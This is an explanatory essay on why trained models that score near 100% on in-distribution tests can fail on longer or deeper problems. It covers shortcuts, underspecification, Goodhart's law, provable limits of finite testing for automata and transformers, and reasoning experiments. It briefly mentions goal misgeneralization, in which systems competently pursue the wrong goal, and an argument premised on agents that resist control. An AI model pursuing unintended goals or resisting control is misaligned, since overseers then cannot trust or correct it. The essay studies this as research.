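# When learned reasoning passes its tests and fails on harder problems

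## The concern and how it relates to Goodhart's law

Developers train a machine-learning model on many problems with known answers. An algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match those answers, and the developers then test the model on new problems, usually from the same source as the training problems. A model can score close to 100% on such a test and still fail on problems of the same kind that are longer, deeper or oddly arranged, because the method it learned works only within the tested range.

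The concern is greatest for multi-step reasoning, such as arithmetic, proof, planning or programming. These problems can be arbitrarily large, so a test covers only a small fraction of them, yet developers rely on test scores to choose between models and decide what to release. Researchers call the failure by several names, including shortcut learning, underspecification and goal misgeneralization. Many also connect it with Goodhart's law, a maxim from economics that a measure stops working once people use it as a target. How well the maxim fits is debatable, and the answer affects what a tester should do.

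### Terms

The *learned procedure* is the method a trained model actually uses to get from a problem to an answer, whether or not its developers intended it. No one writes this method down, so people have to infer it from the model's behaviour or internals. Problems are *in-distribution* when they come from the same generator, with the same settings, as the training problems, and *out-of-distribution* when they don't. For a model trained on sums of two three-digit numbers, 418 + 277 is in-distribution even if that pair never appeared in training, but 41,800,316 + 2 is out-of-distribution because neither number has three digits.

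A *harder instance* is a problem of the same kind that needs more steps, depth or search than the problems in training and testing. A *difficulty axis* is a property along which instances get harder, such as the number of digits in a sum, the depth of a proof or the number of interacting constraints in a puzzle. One kind of problem can have several axes. An instance can be harder, out-of-distribution, or both. Writing a familiar sum in words takes it out of distribution without making the arithmetic harder, while an ordinary random generator occasionally produces a sum that is much harder than the rest but still in distribution.

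A *shortcut* is a rule that gives right answers on the training problems without carrying out the intended procedure. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard illustration, in which a small network was trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were always at the top left or bottom right. The moons were also smaller. The network could therefore sort every training picture correctly by shape, by the number of white pixels, or by position. It learned position, so it did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance once the shapes moved.

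*Underspecification* means that many different learned procedures fit the training and test data equally well. It is a property of the data, training and test together, whereas a shortcut is a fault in one rule. Underspecification can therefore be present even when the model happens to have learned the right procedure.

### The argument

The worry about high scores has four steps.

1. Training and model selection reward agreement with the right answers on one set of problems.
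2. Many procedures agree with the right answers on that set.
3. All of those procedures get the same score, so nobody can tell from the score which one a model has learned.
4. Some of them give different answers on harder instances, and that is where an observer can tell them apart.

According to *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization* (2026), language models whose training rewards only the final answer often do well on in-distribution benchmarks but remain brittle when the problems change slightly. The paper attributes this to the training objective itself, not merely to scale. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue that a static benchmark is a fixed sample from a fixed distribution, so a high score on it cannot show how a model will do when the distribution changes.

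The classic source for the second and third steps is D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. Their simplest case is a textbook model of an epidemic with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the number of days D that a person stays infectious. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, and the early data determine only that difference. A β of 0.3 per day with a D of ten days gives growth of 0.2 per day, and so does a β of 1.2 with a D of one day, so both fit the early case counts equally well. But in the model, about 30% of the population is infected at once at the peak in the first case, and about 1.5% in the second. D'Amour and colleagues show pairs of fits whose peaks differ by orders of magnitude, and which fit the algorithm finds depends on where it starts.

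The same thing happened with real data. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 predictors of eye pressure from genetic data, which differed only in which of several nearly interchangeable genetic variants represented each cluster. The predictors performed about equally well on British test subjects. Their performance varied far more on subjects from other backgrounds, and the rank correlation between the two sets of results was only 0.135. The team also trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed. All scored within a fraction of a point of 75.9% on the usual test, but their performance on altered images remained largely undetermined.

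The spread between copies helps distinguish underspecification from a misleading cue in the training data, which every copy should pick up. D'Amour and colleagues mention such a cue in a skin-lesion classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. Any model that scores best on such data has to use the ink. When the problem is underspecification, a good predictor exists that scores the same as the bad ones, and chance determines which one the developer gets. None of this work concerned multi-step reasoning, so it supports the logic of the argument but doesn't show how often reasoning models fail this way.

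The argument is also sometimes overstated. It shows that a high score does not establish that a model has learned the right procedure, but not that the model has learned a wrong one. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, point out that vastly more predictors fit a finite sample than are correct. But training does not choose among them at random. Every training method favors some rules over others (its *inductive bias*), and Maier and colleagues accept that a model generalizes correctly when this bias matches the structure of the problem. The strength of the concern therefore depends heavily on which procedures training finds, and only experiments on trained models can settle that. How much any finite test could prove, even in principle, is a separate mathematical question.

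### A carry that stops too soon

Addition illustrates the argument. To add two numbers on paper, we work column by column from the right and carry a one to the next column whenever a column totals ten or more. A column whose two digits sum to nine carries a one only if it receives one, which brings its total to ten. A single carry can therefore pass through a whole row of such columns.

Suppose a model has learned all this, except that it can pass a carry through at most two consecutive columns whose digits add up to nine. In the third such column, it correctly writes zero but doesn't carry the one.

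| Sum | Nine-columns the carry must cross | Right answer | Faulty rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 999 + 1 | 2 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 9,999 + 1 | 3 | 10,000 | 0 |
| 45,678 + 54,322 | 4 | 100,000 | 90,000 |
| 123,456,789 + 111,111,111 | 1 | 234,567,900 | 234,567,900 |

The rule is never wrong on numbers of up to three digits, because one column has to start the carry and the carry can then cross at most two others. Someone could test all million pairs and find no error.

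Suppose the tester moves to five-digit numbers, with every digit random from 0 to 9. Two random digits sum to ten or more with probability 0.45 and to exactly nine with probability 0.1. An error needs one column that starts a carry and three columns directly to its left that each sum to nine. This pattern fits in two places in a five-digit sum but cannot occur in both at once, so the error rate is 2 × 0.45 × 0.1³ = 0.0009, or 0.09%. In 1,000 random pairs, the tester has a 0.9991¹⁰⁰⁰ chance, about 41%, of seeing no error. A tester who thinks about carries and tries 9,999 + 1 finds the fault immediately.

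Longer random numbers seldom expose the faulty rule, which is still right about 99.2% of the time with 20-digit numbers and about 96% with 100-digit numbers. Yet it fails on a four-digit sum. Longer additions are generally harder, but whether this rule fails depends on the longest run of nines a carry has to cross, and length is a poor measure of that.

Those averages can also hide the difference between a faulty rule and random errors. Suppose a second model applies the correct rule but makes a random error about once in every 2,200 columns. Its accuracy at each length would be almost the same as that of the model with the faulty rule. The second model's only weakness is its *per-step reliability*, the probability of carrying out one step correctly, so it will nearly always get 9,999 + 1 right, while the first model will always get it wrong. To tell the two apart, a tester has to choose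 specific problems like this one, or at least check where the errors occur.

Both patterns have real counterparts. In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) studied small open language models, which write the leftmost digit of a sum first and so have to anticipate carries. They found evidence of a rule that looks exactly one column ahead. In 147 + 255 the middle digits sum to nine, so the first digit of the answer depends on the last column, which the rule ignores. They calculated that a rule that guesses whenever the next column sums to nine would get the first digit right 97.4% of the time, and two of the models scored between 94.6% and 98.0%. The match is looser than these figures suggest, because the calculation treats all nineteen possible column sums as equally common. With random digits, a nine comes up one time in ten and the rule would score 95%. Targeted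 tests provide better evidence. When Baeumel and colleagues sorted sums by carry pattern, the models had trouble with the first digit exactly when the middle digits summed to nine. *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* (2023), an earlier study of small models that had to extrapolate to 20-digit sums, likewise found almost all failures in sums with at least three carries, two of them in a row.

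Random slips also occurred in much larger models. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and other models from 2024 and 2025 on adding two numbers of up to 100 digits and writing only the answer. Accuracy generally fell as the numbers grew, but GPT-5 did better when the number of digits was a multiple of three, probably because it processes digits in groups of three. Many errors were wrong carries in columns that summed to nine or ten. These errors looked largely independent of one another, so the probability of getting a sum with n such columns right is (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance of a slip in each column. Random slips are a different defect from a missing rule and need a different remedy.

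### Goodhart's law and its four variants

In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the popular version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Here the measure is the score on in-distribution problems, and the goal is a model that solves problems of that kind at any difficulty it will meet.

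The most widely used breakdown of the law is that of Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. In their set-up a decision-maker cares about a goal G but can observe only a proxy M, and keeps whatever scores above some threshold on M. A Goodhart effect occurs when this selection breaks the statistical relationship between M and G. They distinguish four ways it can happen:

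- Regressional: the proxy is the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for lucky noise.
- Extremal: selection pushes into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds.
- Causal: the decision-maker's own intervention raises the proxy by a route that bypasses the goal.
- Adversarial: another agent, with goals of its own, exploits the proxy.

The extremal variant fits best. Among people, a perfect score on three-digit sums is good evidence of being able to add, since hardly anyone gets there without learning to carry. Training searches a far wider space of procedures and selects strongly for high scores, which truncated versions of the correct rule can achieve just as well as the rule itself. The link between score and ability observed in people therefore need not hold for the procedures that training finds. Manheim and Garrabrant connect this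 variant with "out of sample prediction" in machine learning. One cause they give is learning a relationship over too narrow a range, even though nothing about the world changes outside that range. The truncated carry is an example, because the laws of addition are the same at five digits as at three. In the definition, "extremal" describes the score of the selected model, not the size of the problem on which it later fails.

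Regressional effects arise when a developer picks the highest-scoring of many models. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks language models by users' votes between anonymous answers. Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the site before it released Llama 4. To test the effect of selection alone, Singh and colleagues, several of whom work at Meta's competitor Cohere, entered the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. The error bars were roughly 20 points either way. If those are the usual 95% intervals, luck alone would make the highest-scoring of 27 equally good models look about 22 points stronger than it is. A fresh test from the same source corrects that kind of overstatement, but it would not help with the truncated carry, which is as invisible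 on a second set of three-digit sums as on the first.

The causal variant applies when developers train on the test or on close imitations of it. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who drills general test-taking skills, which makes scores a weaker measure of anything else. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, increasing the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% raised its win rate on a test in the Arena's style from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. The adversarial variant needs a second agent with its own aims, such as a company that games a leaderboard. It doesn't apply to a rule for adding numbers, which has no aims.

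One critic has argued in print that the scheme is too broad. If taller people are on average better at basketball, choosing the tallest candidate gives an imperfect result, but height was an imperfect measure to begin with and has not become a worse one. On that view, "regressional Goodhart" is just measurement error, and "adversarial" lumps together many different conflicts of interest. The first complaint seems right when noise is the only problem, because the top scorer is still the best bet and the only mistake is to believe its score. The criticism does not apply to the extremal variant, in which the measure no longer indicates what it was meant to measure in the region that selection reaches. Manheim and Garrabrant also concede that their categories do not match what Goodhart originally discussed.

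*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) later examined how severe the damage is. It models the proxy as the goal plus a discrepancy and examines what happens to the goal as selection on the proxy becomes extreme. With no Goodhart effect, the proxy stays informative and the goal reaches its maximum. In the benign case, the correlation between proxy and goal falls to zero but the goal still reaches its maximum. In the weak case the goal stays short of its maximum, and in the strong case it falls to its minimum. The effect is benign if, for example, goal and discrepancy are independent and normally distributed and the discrepancy has a quarter of the goal's variance. Each additional point of proxy then still adds 0.8 of a point of goal on average. If extreme discrepancies are much more common than extreme values of the goal, the effect can be strong. In one of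 the paper's examples, large discrepancies also tend to occur with small values of the goal, and selection then drives the goal towards zero.

These limits do not apply literally to test scores, which stop at 100%, but the grading is useful because it makes the question of whether Goodhart's law applies measurable. The test is whether accuracy on harder instances keeps rising, levels off, or falls as training raises the easy score.

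### Distribution shift or Goodhart's law?

Some researchers would not treat this failure as a case of Goodhart's law. They would argue that a model trained on short sums that fails on long ones has met a distribution shift, and statisticians have long known that a fitted rule may fail outside its data. Nobody optimized the model on long sums, and its score on short sums still accurately measures its performance on short sums. The literature on goal misgeneralization, in which systems competently pursue the wrong goal in new situations, makes a similar distinction. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, stress that this can happen even when the developers specified the task correctly, and *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls it "a distinct problem" from a badly chosen reward.

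Part of this objection is mistaken, because Goodhart's law also concerns cases where people optimize a proxy rather than the goal itself. The law does require that optimizing the proxy cause it to stop tracking the goal. Maier and colleagues argue that this happens here because a finite training set specifies the objective on only some of the possible inputs. Minimizing error on that set therefore already means optimizing a proxy, and they count failure to generalize as another kind of misspecification. (They also call for a limit on how far anyone optimizes general-purpose AI, but that relies on further premises about agents that resist control.) Their reply is fair, but it makes nearly every machine learning failure an instance of Goodhart's law, which is too broad a category to be of much use to a tester.

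How directly Goodhart's law applies depends on the role the test played. Suppose a developer trains one model, opens a sealed test once and reports the result, so the test did not guide any of the developer's choices. If the model later fails on runs of nines, its score was still a valid measure of in-distribution accuracy, and the problem is underspecification. Goodhart's law applies only in the broad sense that the training error was under optimization pressure.

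Suppose instead that the developer trains 200 versions and keeps the one with the highest test score, or stops training when that score peaks. The test score is now a target. It will be somewhat too high, and the selection process favors anything that raises it, including shortcuts. If test problems or imitations of them enter the training data, the causal variant of Goodhart's law also applies.

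A fresh test from the same source helps to separate these cases. The score should repeat if the original test guided nothing, and slip a little if the developer selected on it. It may fall a long way if the actual test problems leaked into training. If the developer trained on imitations of them, the score may not fall at all, and only tests of another style would show that the gain doesn't generalize. But in every case, a model with the truncated carry would pass the fresh test too, as long as the sums stay at three digits. Only harder problems expose the flaw, and they can become unreliable as tests in the same way once developers select on them. For example, if the developer adds sums with three nines in a row to the training data and keeps whichever model passes them, that model may still drop its carry at the sixth nine in a longer row.

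## What a finite set of tests can prove

When a model passes a set of random tests without a failure, a tester can calculate an upper limit on its failure rate. Suppose the model fails on a fraction p of the problems that a generator produces. The chance that it solves n independent problems correctly is then (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.001 and n = 3,000, that is just under 5%. If the model solves all 3,000 problems, the tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is no more than about 0.1%. In general, the 95% limit is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three, so showing that failures are ten times rarer takes ten times as many tests.

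The rule works whatever procedure the model has learned, but it limits only the average failure rate on problems from the same source as the tests. The truncated carry described earlier fails on about 0.09% of random five-digit sums, so a model that uses it has roughly a 7% chance of getting 3,000 of them right in a row. The tester would then correctly conclude that the failure rate is at most 0.1%, but the model would still get 9,999 + 1 wrong every time.

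The tests also must not be used to choose the model, because selection favors models that scored well by luck. The limit is also weaker if the mix of problems in use differs from the mix in the tests. If no problem is more than 20 times as common in use as in the tests, the failure rate in use is at most 20 × 0.1% = 2%. If some problems in use could never have come up in the tests, this calculation gives no limit.

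### A fault just past the tested range

To conclude anything about harder problems, a tester needs a different kind of argument, one showing that success on every problem up to some difficulty guarantees success beyond it. *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (Yang, Li et al., 2026) gives a simple case where no level of difficulty is enough. The problems are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the right answer to each is 0. For each problem, a rival function answers 1 on that problem and 0 on all the others. Testing problems 1 to n eliminates the first n rivals and leaves all the rest, however large n is.

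Addition has rival rules of the same kind. Suppose a rule adds correctly except that it can pass a carry through at most k consecutive columns whose digits sum to nine. It is right on all numbers of up to k + 1 digits, so testing every pair of numbers of up to d digits eliminates only the rules with k below d − 1.

A learner can nevertheless be right when no test could prove it. If the true function is all-zero, a learner that starts with that function and abandons it only when an answer contradicts it is right from the beginning, even though infinitely many other functions always fit the answers seen so far. Training may well favor simple functions in a similar way, but the test results would look the same if it didn't.

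### Procedures of limited size

Rival procedures that match the correct one on early problems and fail later generally take more space to describe the later they fail. For example, a procedure that first fails on problem 1,000,000 has to contain that number in some form. If the tester knows a limit on the size of the learned procedure, only finitely many rivals are possible, and some finite set of tests is enough to distinguish them all.

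*Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (Chen, Ma and Li, 2025) defines the *length complexity* of a class of procedures at size c as the smallest n such that any two procedures of size at most c that ever give different outputs do so on some input of length n or less. If the correct procedure and the learned one both fit within size c and agree on every input up to length n, they agree on all inputs.

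The definition works best for finite automata. A finite automaton reads a string one symbol at a time, moving among a fixed set of states, and outputs yes or no depending on the state where it stops. If two automata with at most c states each give different outputs on some string, they do so on a string of length at most 2c − 2.

The proof pools the states of both automata, at most 2c in all, and puts two states in the same group if starting from either one gives the same answers on every string up to some length. For the empty string there are at most two groups, the yes states and the no states. Allowing strings one symbol longer either splits a group or changes nothing, and once a step changes nothing, no later step will. Since there are at most 2c groups, the grouping is final after at most 2c − 2 steps. If the two automata's starting states are in the same group at that point, the automata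 agree on strings of every length.

For c = 10, testing all strings of up to 18 symbols is enough. With an alphabet of 0 and 1, that is 524,287 strings. For c = 2, seven strings are enough. If an automaton is known to have two states and correctly reports whether the number of 1s is even on the empty string, 0, 1, 00, 01, 10 and 11, it will do so on every string.

That proof depends mainly on the limit on states, without which seven right answers show almost nothing. Even with a limit, a device with a sizable memory needs very long tests. One with 40 bits of memory can have 2⁴⁰ states, and the formula then requires strings of about two trillion symbols. A rule that drops the carry after k nines needs k + 2 states (no carry, or a carry that has crossed 0, 1, and so on up to k columns), so a limit on states also limits how late the fault can appear.

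For some classes of procedure, nobody can compute the required length. Chen and colleagues proved that a computable limit exists exactly when an algorithm can decide whether two given procedures always agree. If the limit is computable, an algorithm can decide this by comparing the two procedures on all inputs up to that length. Conversely, an algorithm that decides agreement can remove the equivalent pairs among procedures up to size c. For each remaining pair, a search will then find an input on which the two procedures differ, and the length of the longest such input is the limit.

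No such algorithm exists for context-free grammars, the systems of rules that describe nested structures such as the syntax of programming languages. Each size of grammar has a sufficient length, because there are only finitely many grammars of that size. But any program that estimates this length from the grammar's size will give too low a number for some sizes.

### Transformers and C-RASP

Most current language models are *transformers*, neural networks in which each position in a text gathers information from earlier positions through weighted averages. This mechanism is called *attention*. Theorists often study transformers through C-RASP, a small programming language that captures what certain idealized transformers can compute. At each position in a string, a C-RASP program can check which symbol is there and count how many positions so far meet a condition. It can then add, subtract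 and compare these counts, and combine the results with "and", "or" and "not".

A C-RASP program can, for example, check that parentheses balance and never nest more than four deep. At every position, the number of opening parentheses so far minus the number of closing ones must be between 0 and 4, and at the end the difference must be 0. The program has depth two because it first counts parentheses and then counts the positions where the difference falls outside that range. Depth in C-RASP corresponds to layers in a transformer.

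Chen and colleagues found computable limits for a simple form of one-layer program and a restricted form of two-layer program. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) proved that C-RASP in general has no computable limit from depth two onward. The results are compatible because the restricted two-layer form does not allow constants such as the 4 in the parenthesis program, and cannot express that program.

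Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues base their proof on Hilbert's tenth problem. In 1900 David Hilbert asked for a method to decide whether any given polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a solution in whole numbers. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no such method exists. The proof by Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues turns each equation into a C-RASP program that accepts a string only if the string spells out a solution.

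1. Break the equation into small ones of the forms x = c, x + y = z and x · y = z, where the variables stand for 0, 1, 2 and so on.
2. Let the number of times a letter occurs in a string stand for the value of that variable. Constants and sums are then easy to check by comparing counts.
3. For a product, require a string with n copies of x followed by m identical blocks. Each block consists of n copies of z, one y, n copies of a second letter Z, and one Y. For 2 · 3 = 6 the string is xx zzyZZY zzyZZY zzyZZY (without the spaces), which contains two x's, three y's and six z's.
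4. Join the strings for all the small equations, with separators between them, and require each variable to have the same count in every part.

The capital letters are there because C-RASP keeps only running totals and cannot start a new count for each block. At every y, the program checks that the number of z's so far exceeds the number of Z's by exactly the number of x's. At every Y, it checks that the numbers of z's and Z's are equal. Together, these checks ensure that every block has the right size.

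The finished program rejects every string if the equation has no solution, and otherwise accepts the strings that encode solutions. It therefore computes either the all-zero function or one of its rivals. If someone could compute how far to test, they could find out whether the equation has a solution by running the program on all strings up to that length. Matiyasevich proved that no general method can decide whether such equations have solutions, so no general method can compute how far to test.

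The strings can be extremely long even for a simple-looking equation. The smallest positive whole numbers that satisfy x² = 61y² + 1 are x = 1,766,319,049 and y = 226,153,980. A short program can encode this equation and require y to be at least 1, but any string it accepts must contain at least x² letters, so it rejects every string of fewer than three quintillion symbols.

### What rounding changes

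These transformers round their numbers everywhere except inside attention, which lets them count exactly in inputs of any length. Real computers round inside attention too. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues show that transformers that round everywhere, called *fixed-precision* transformers, are equivalent to a weaker version of C-RASP. Its programs can add counts and compare them with a constant but cannot subtract one count from another. For example, they can check whether an input has at least 50 a's, but not whether it has more a's than b's.

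For this weaker class, a computable limit exists. It grows exponentially with the size of the transformer, and no better general limit is possible. For example, a one-layer transformer whose numbers have p bits can accept exactly those strings with at least 2ᵖ a's. Tests on strings shorter than 2ᵖ symbols can't distinguish it from a transformer that rejects everything. With 16-bit numbers, that length is 65,536 symbols.

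| Procedures | Measure of size | Test length that suffices |
|---|---|---|
| Finite automata | number of states c | 2c − 2 |
| Context-free grammars | length of the grammar | no computable limit |
| One-layer C-RASP, simple form | largest constant T | proportional to T² |
| Two-layer C-RASP, restricted form | T and the number K of first-layer conditions | T to a power proportional to K |
| C-RASP, depth two or more | length of the program | no computable limit |
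| Fixed-precision transformers | bits, width and depth | exponential in the size |

Nobody can test every string of up to 65,536 symbols, but most of those tests are unnecessary. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proves that if two programs in the weaker language behave differently on any string, they also do so on one with a short compressed description, such as "a, 65,536 times, then b". This reduces the number of test strings from doubly exponential in the size of the program to exponential. That is still far too many for a large model, but the result supports testing long, repetitive inputs, such as 1 added to a long row of nines.

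### Other ways of ordering the tests

All these limits assume that the tester works upward by length. Yang, Li and colleagues also consider other orders. In their set-up, the learner goes through an infinite set of problems in growing finite batches, ordered by length, proof depth or anything else, and sees the right answer to every problem in each batch. They ask how many batches the learner needs before it has the whole function right.

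If the number may depend on both the function and the order, a finite number suffices exactly when the candidate functions are *countable*, meaning they can be put in a list. The learner picks the first candidate on the list that fits the answers so far. The answers eventually contradict every wrong candidate ahead of the right one, so the learner settles on the right one. Computer programs are countable, and so are transformers with finitely many digits in their weights, so this covers any model a computer can run. However, the result doesn't guarantee that anyone will ever know when the learner has settled.

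If the same number of tests, taken in a given order, has to be enough for every candidate, the class of candidates must be finite. N yes-or-no answers can tell apart at most 2ᴺ candidates, so in an infinite class at least two will give the same answers to all N tests. The limits on length therefore need a limit on size.

With infinitely many problems and at least three candidates, no fixed number of tests is always enough to identify the right candidate, regardless of which problems are tested first. Take any three candidates that answer yes or no. On each problem at least two of them agree, and there are only three possible pairs, so some pair agrees on infinitely many problems. If those problems are tested first, the learner can see any finite number of them and still not know which of the two is right.

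A guarantee for longer inputs therefore does not extend to deeper proofs or longer plans, even with the same transformer. The theorem shows only that a bad order exists for any class, and its proof builds one by putting the uninformative problems first. Whether a natural order such as proof depth is also bad must be checked for each kind of problem. For the truncated carry, testing three-digit sums before longer ones is a bad order only briefly, because four-digit sums expose the fault.

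Tolerating some errors helps if the order is fixed. A learner that fits every tested answer can be wrong only on untested problems, so if 99% of the problems in use fall inside a fully tested range, its error rate is at most 1%. But Yang, Li and colleagues show that no number of batches keeps the error small in every order. A large enough random sample works for any finite class if every problem has some chance of appearing in it. But if some problems can never appear, even an unlimited sample may leave two candidates that both fit it.

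### How much this matters for real models

The negative theorems use a strict standard, under which the learned procedure must be right on every input of every length and the limit must hold for the hardest function of a given size. Users of an adding model don't need it to handle sums with three quintillion digits. Setting a maximum length also removes the uncomputability. Zetzsche and colleagues note that on strings of up to n symbols, any C-RASP program can be rewritten in the weaker language at a size that grows only polynomially with n. There are still too many inputs to check, as is ordinarily the case in testing.

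Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues argue that their theorem is relevant because its assumptions favor the learner. The learner sees every string up to the chosen length and fits them all perfectly, so real training on limited data should do worse. This is a good argument against any general guarantee, but it is much weaker for a particular task such as addition. That task may be far easier than the worst function of its size, and training may favor the right procedure long before the tests have ruled out the alternatives.

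The size of the shortest program does seem to track real difficulty. Experiments with related languages suggest that transformers tend to succeed on longer inputs when a task has a short program. Zetzsche and colleagues discuss an apparent exception, checking that a string contains an even number of a's, up to some maximum. C-RASP can express this, so the theory predicts success given enough data, but trained transformers fail even when the maximum is only 50. They attribute the failure to the program's size. The program has to list every allowed number separately, so it grows with the maximum, and their upper limit on the number of training strings needed grows exponentially with it. Checking for more than k a's takes a much shorter program, and trained models generalize almost perfectly on that task. An upper limit doesn't prove that the even-number task needs that much data, but the difference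 between the two tasks fits this explanation.

*Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (Izzo, Nichani and Lee, 2025) relaxes the requirement of exact correctness. Suppose two one-layer transformers differ by at most a small error ε on all inputs up to length N. The paper bounds how large N must be for them to differ by at most a constant multiple of ε on inputs of any length. The bound is the larger of two quantities. One grows as 1/ε², so halving ε quadruples it, and it also grows with the size of the weights and the vocabulary.

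The other quantity is 2 to the power p/γ, where p is the number of bits and γ is the smallest gap between two different attention scores. Past that length, rounding leaves only the highest-scoring positions with any weight. With 16 bits, the length is 65,536 if the gap is 1, but over four billion if the gap is one half. Izzo and colleagues think shorter inputs may often be enough.

The proof replaces a long input with a short one that has nearly the same proportions of each symbol among the positions that receive attention. Both transformers then give nearly the same outputs on the short input as on the long one, so if they agree on the first they roughly agree on the second. This requires several assumptions:

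- Any information about position must repeat with a fixed period or concern only the last few symbols.
- For guarantees about average error, short and long inputs must have similar statistics. Izzo and colleagues assume that each string's symbols are drawn independently from one set of frequencies. An error of ε at short lengths can then grow to the order of √ε, for example from 1% to about 10%.
- For two-layer transformers, they assume unlimited precision, and the required length can grow exponentially with the size of the first layer's weights.

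Tests on short texts can't prove that a model will succeed on longer ones without some assumption about the inputs. If short texts used one half of the vocabulary and long texts used the other, success on the short texts would show nothing about the long ones. The vocabulary could switch at any length, including just past the longest text tested.

Smoothness is the assumption that matters most for reasoning. The two-layer result assumes that a small change in the proportions changes the output only a little. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues point out that simulating C-RASP seems to require violating this assumption, which is why a two-layer limit is compatible with their own theorem. The assumption suits a task such as estimating how often a word occurs, but not a long sum, where changing one digit in a million barely affects the proportions yet can start a carry that alters the whole answer.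 When Izzo and colleagues trained small transformers on tasks that fit the theory, the error levelled off as test inputs got longer, and at a lower level when the training inputs had been longer.

*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) proves a guarantee for any number of layers by requiring agreement on most strings rather than all. The guarantee applies to fixed-precision transformers without position information, tested on strings chosen uniformly at random. If the learned transformer differs from the correct one on at most a fraction ε of strings up to a sufficient length, it differs on less than 3ε of strings up to any greater length. By the rule of three, 3,000 random tests without a failure would put ε below about 0.1%, and therefore the failure rate on longer random strings below about 0.3%.

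This is because the comparison between two such transformers behaves like an automaton that can never return to a state it has left. Each new symbol has some chance of moving it forward, so on long enough random strings it has nearly always reached a final state, and extra length reveals nothing new. For the same reason, a few long strings can reveal more than many short ones. As a rough illustration, a tester limited to 15,000 columns of digits would catch the truncated carry an average of about 2.7 times with 3,000 five-digit sums and about six times with 150 hundred-digit sums.

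But the sufficient length is impractically large for real models. One of the two formulas for it includes the number of values a computer number can take, raised to the power of an attention unit's width plus one. With 16-bit numbers and a width of 64, that term alone has more than 300 digits. Henry and colleagues say they can predict the shape of the trade-off between length and number of examples, but not yet realistic figures.

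Another approach measures how common correct procedures are among all those a network could represent. Zhu and Chiang (2026), in *Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers*, calculate the share of a one-layer transformer's weight settings that solve a task on every input of length n. For a task about the first symbol, the share stays roughly constant as n grows. It shrinks as 1/(n log n) for deciding which of two symbols is in the majority, and as 1/n³ for looking up a symbol by its position, so doubling the length cuts the share to an eighth. For deciding whether a count is even, the share is zero.

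This order matches how difficult it was in earlier experiments to get transformers to handle longer inputs on the same tasks. The analysis also suggested a design change that should slow the shrinkage for looking up a symbol from 1/n³ to 1/n. With that change, accuracy at ten times the training length rose from 60% to 85%. Training doesn't pick weights at random, so the share of correct settings is only a rough guide to what training will find. Unlike the worst-case limits, though, it gives different predictions for tasks that a transformer of the same size can express.

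## Experiments on models trained from scratch

Researchers can find out which procedures models learn by training small models on problems the researchers fully control. They choose a problem with a known solution method, so a program can generate instances at a set difficulty and compute the right answers. They train a model on one range of difficulty, check that it does well on new problems from that range, and then test it on problems outside it. Apart from occasional errors, a model that had learned the intended method would do equally well on both sets of problems.

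Because the researchers generate the training data themselves, they also know what the model has seen, which is rarely true of a commercial language model. Some studies instead train an existing language model further on the chosen problem (*fine-tuning*). The researchers then have less control over what the model has seen, but the test works the same way.

### SimpleLogic

In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) used a family of small logic problems called SimpleLogic. Each problem lists facts about a person, some if-then rules and a query, such as "Alice is smart. Alice is cautious. If smart and cautious, then sad. If sad, then quiet. Is Alice quiet?" The answer is yes, and the proof has depth two. The adjectives carry no meaning, so knowledge of the world doesn't help. A problem has 5 to 30 adjectives, at most four times as many rules, and a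 depth of 0 to 6. A simple method called *forward chaining* solves all of them by applying every rule whose conditions hold, adding the conclusions to the facts, and repeating until nothing new follows.

Zhang and colleagues first showed that BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, can solve their reasoning problems. They set the weights of a twelve-layer BERT by hand, so that the first layer parses the text and each later layer carries out one round of forward chaining. This version solved every problem up to depth 10, so a lack of capacity could not explain any failure by a trained BERT.

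If training problems were drawn with equal probability from all possible problems, over 99.99% would have the maximum of 30 adjectives and 120 rules. Zhang and colleagues therefore wrote two generators that vary these numbers. The "rule-priority" generator picks facts and rules at random and then works out which adjectives are true. The "label-priority" generator decides at random which adjectives are true and then picks facts and rules that fit. Either can produce any problem in the family. They drew 560,000 examples from each generator, 80,000 for each depth, and divided them into training, validation and test sets. The table gives BERT's accuracy in percent.

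| Trained on | Tested on | Depth 0 | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-priority | Rule-priority | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Rule-priority | Label-priority | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
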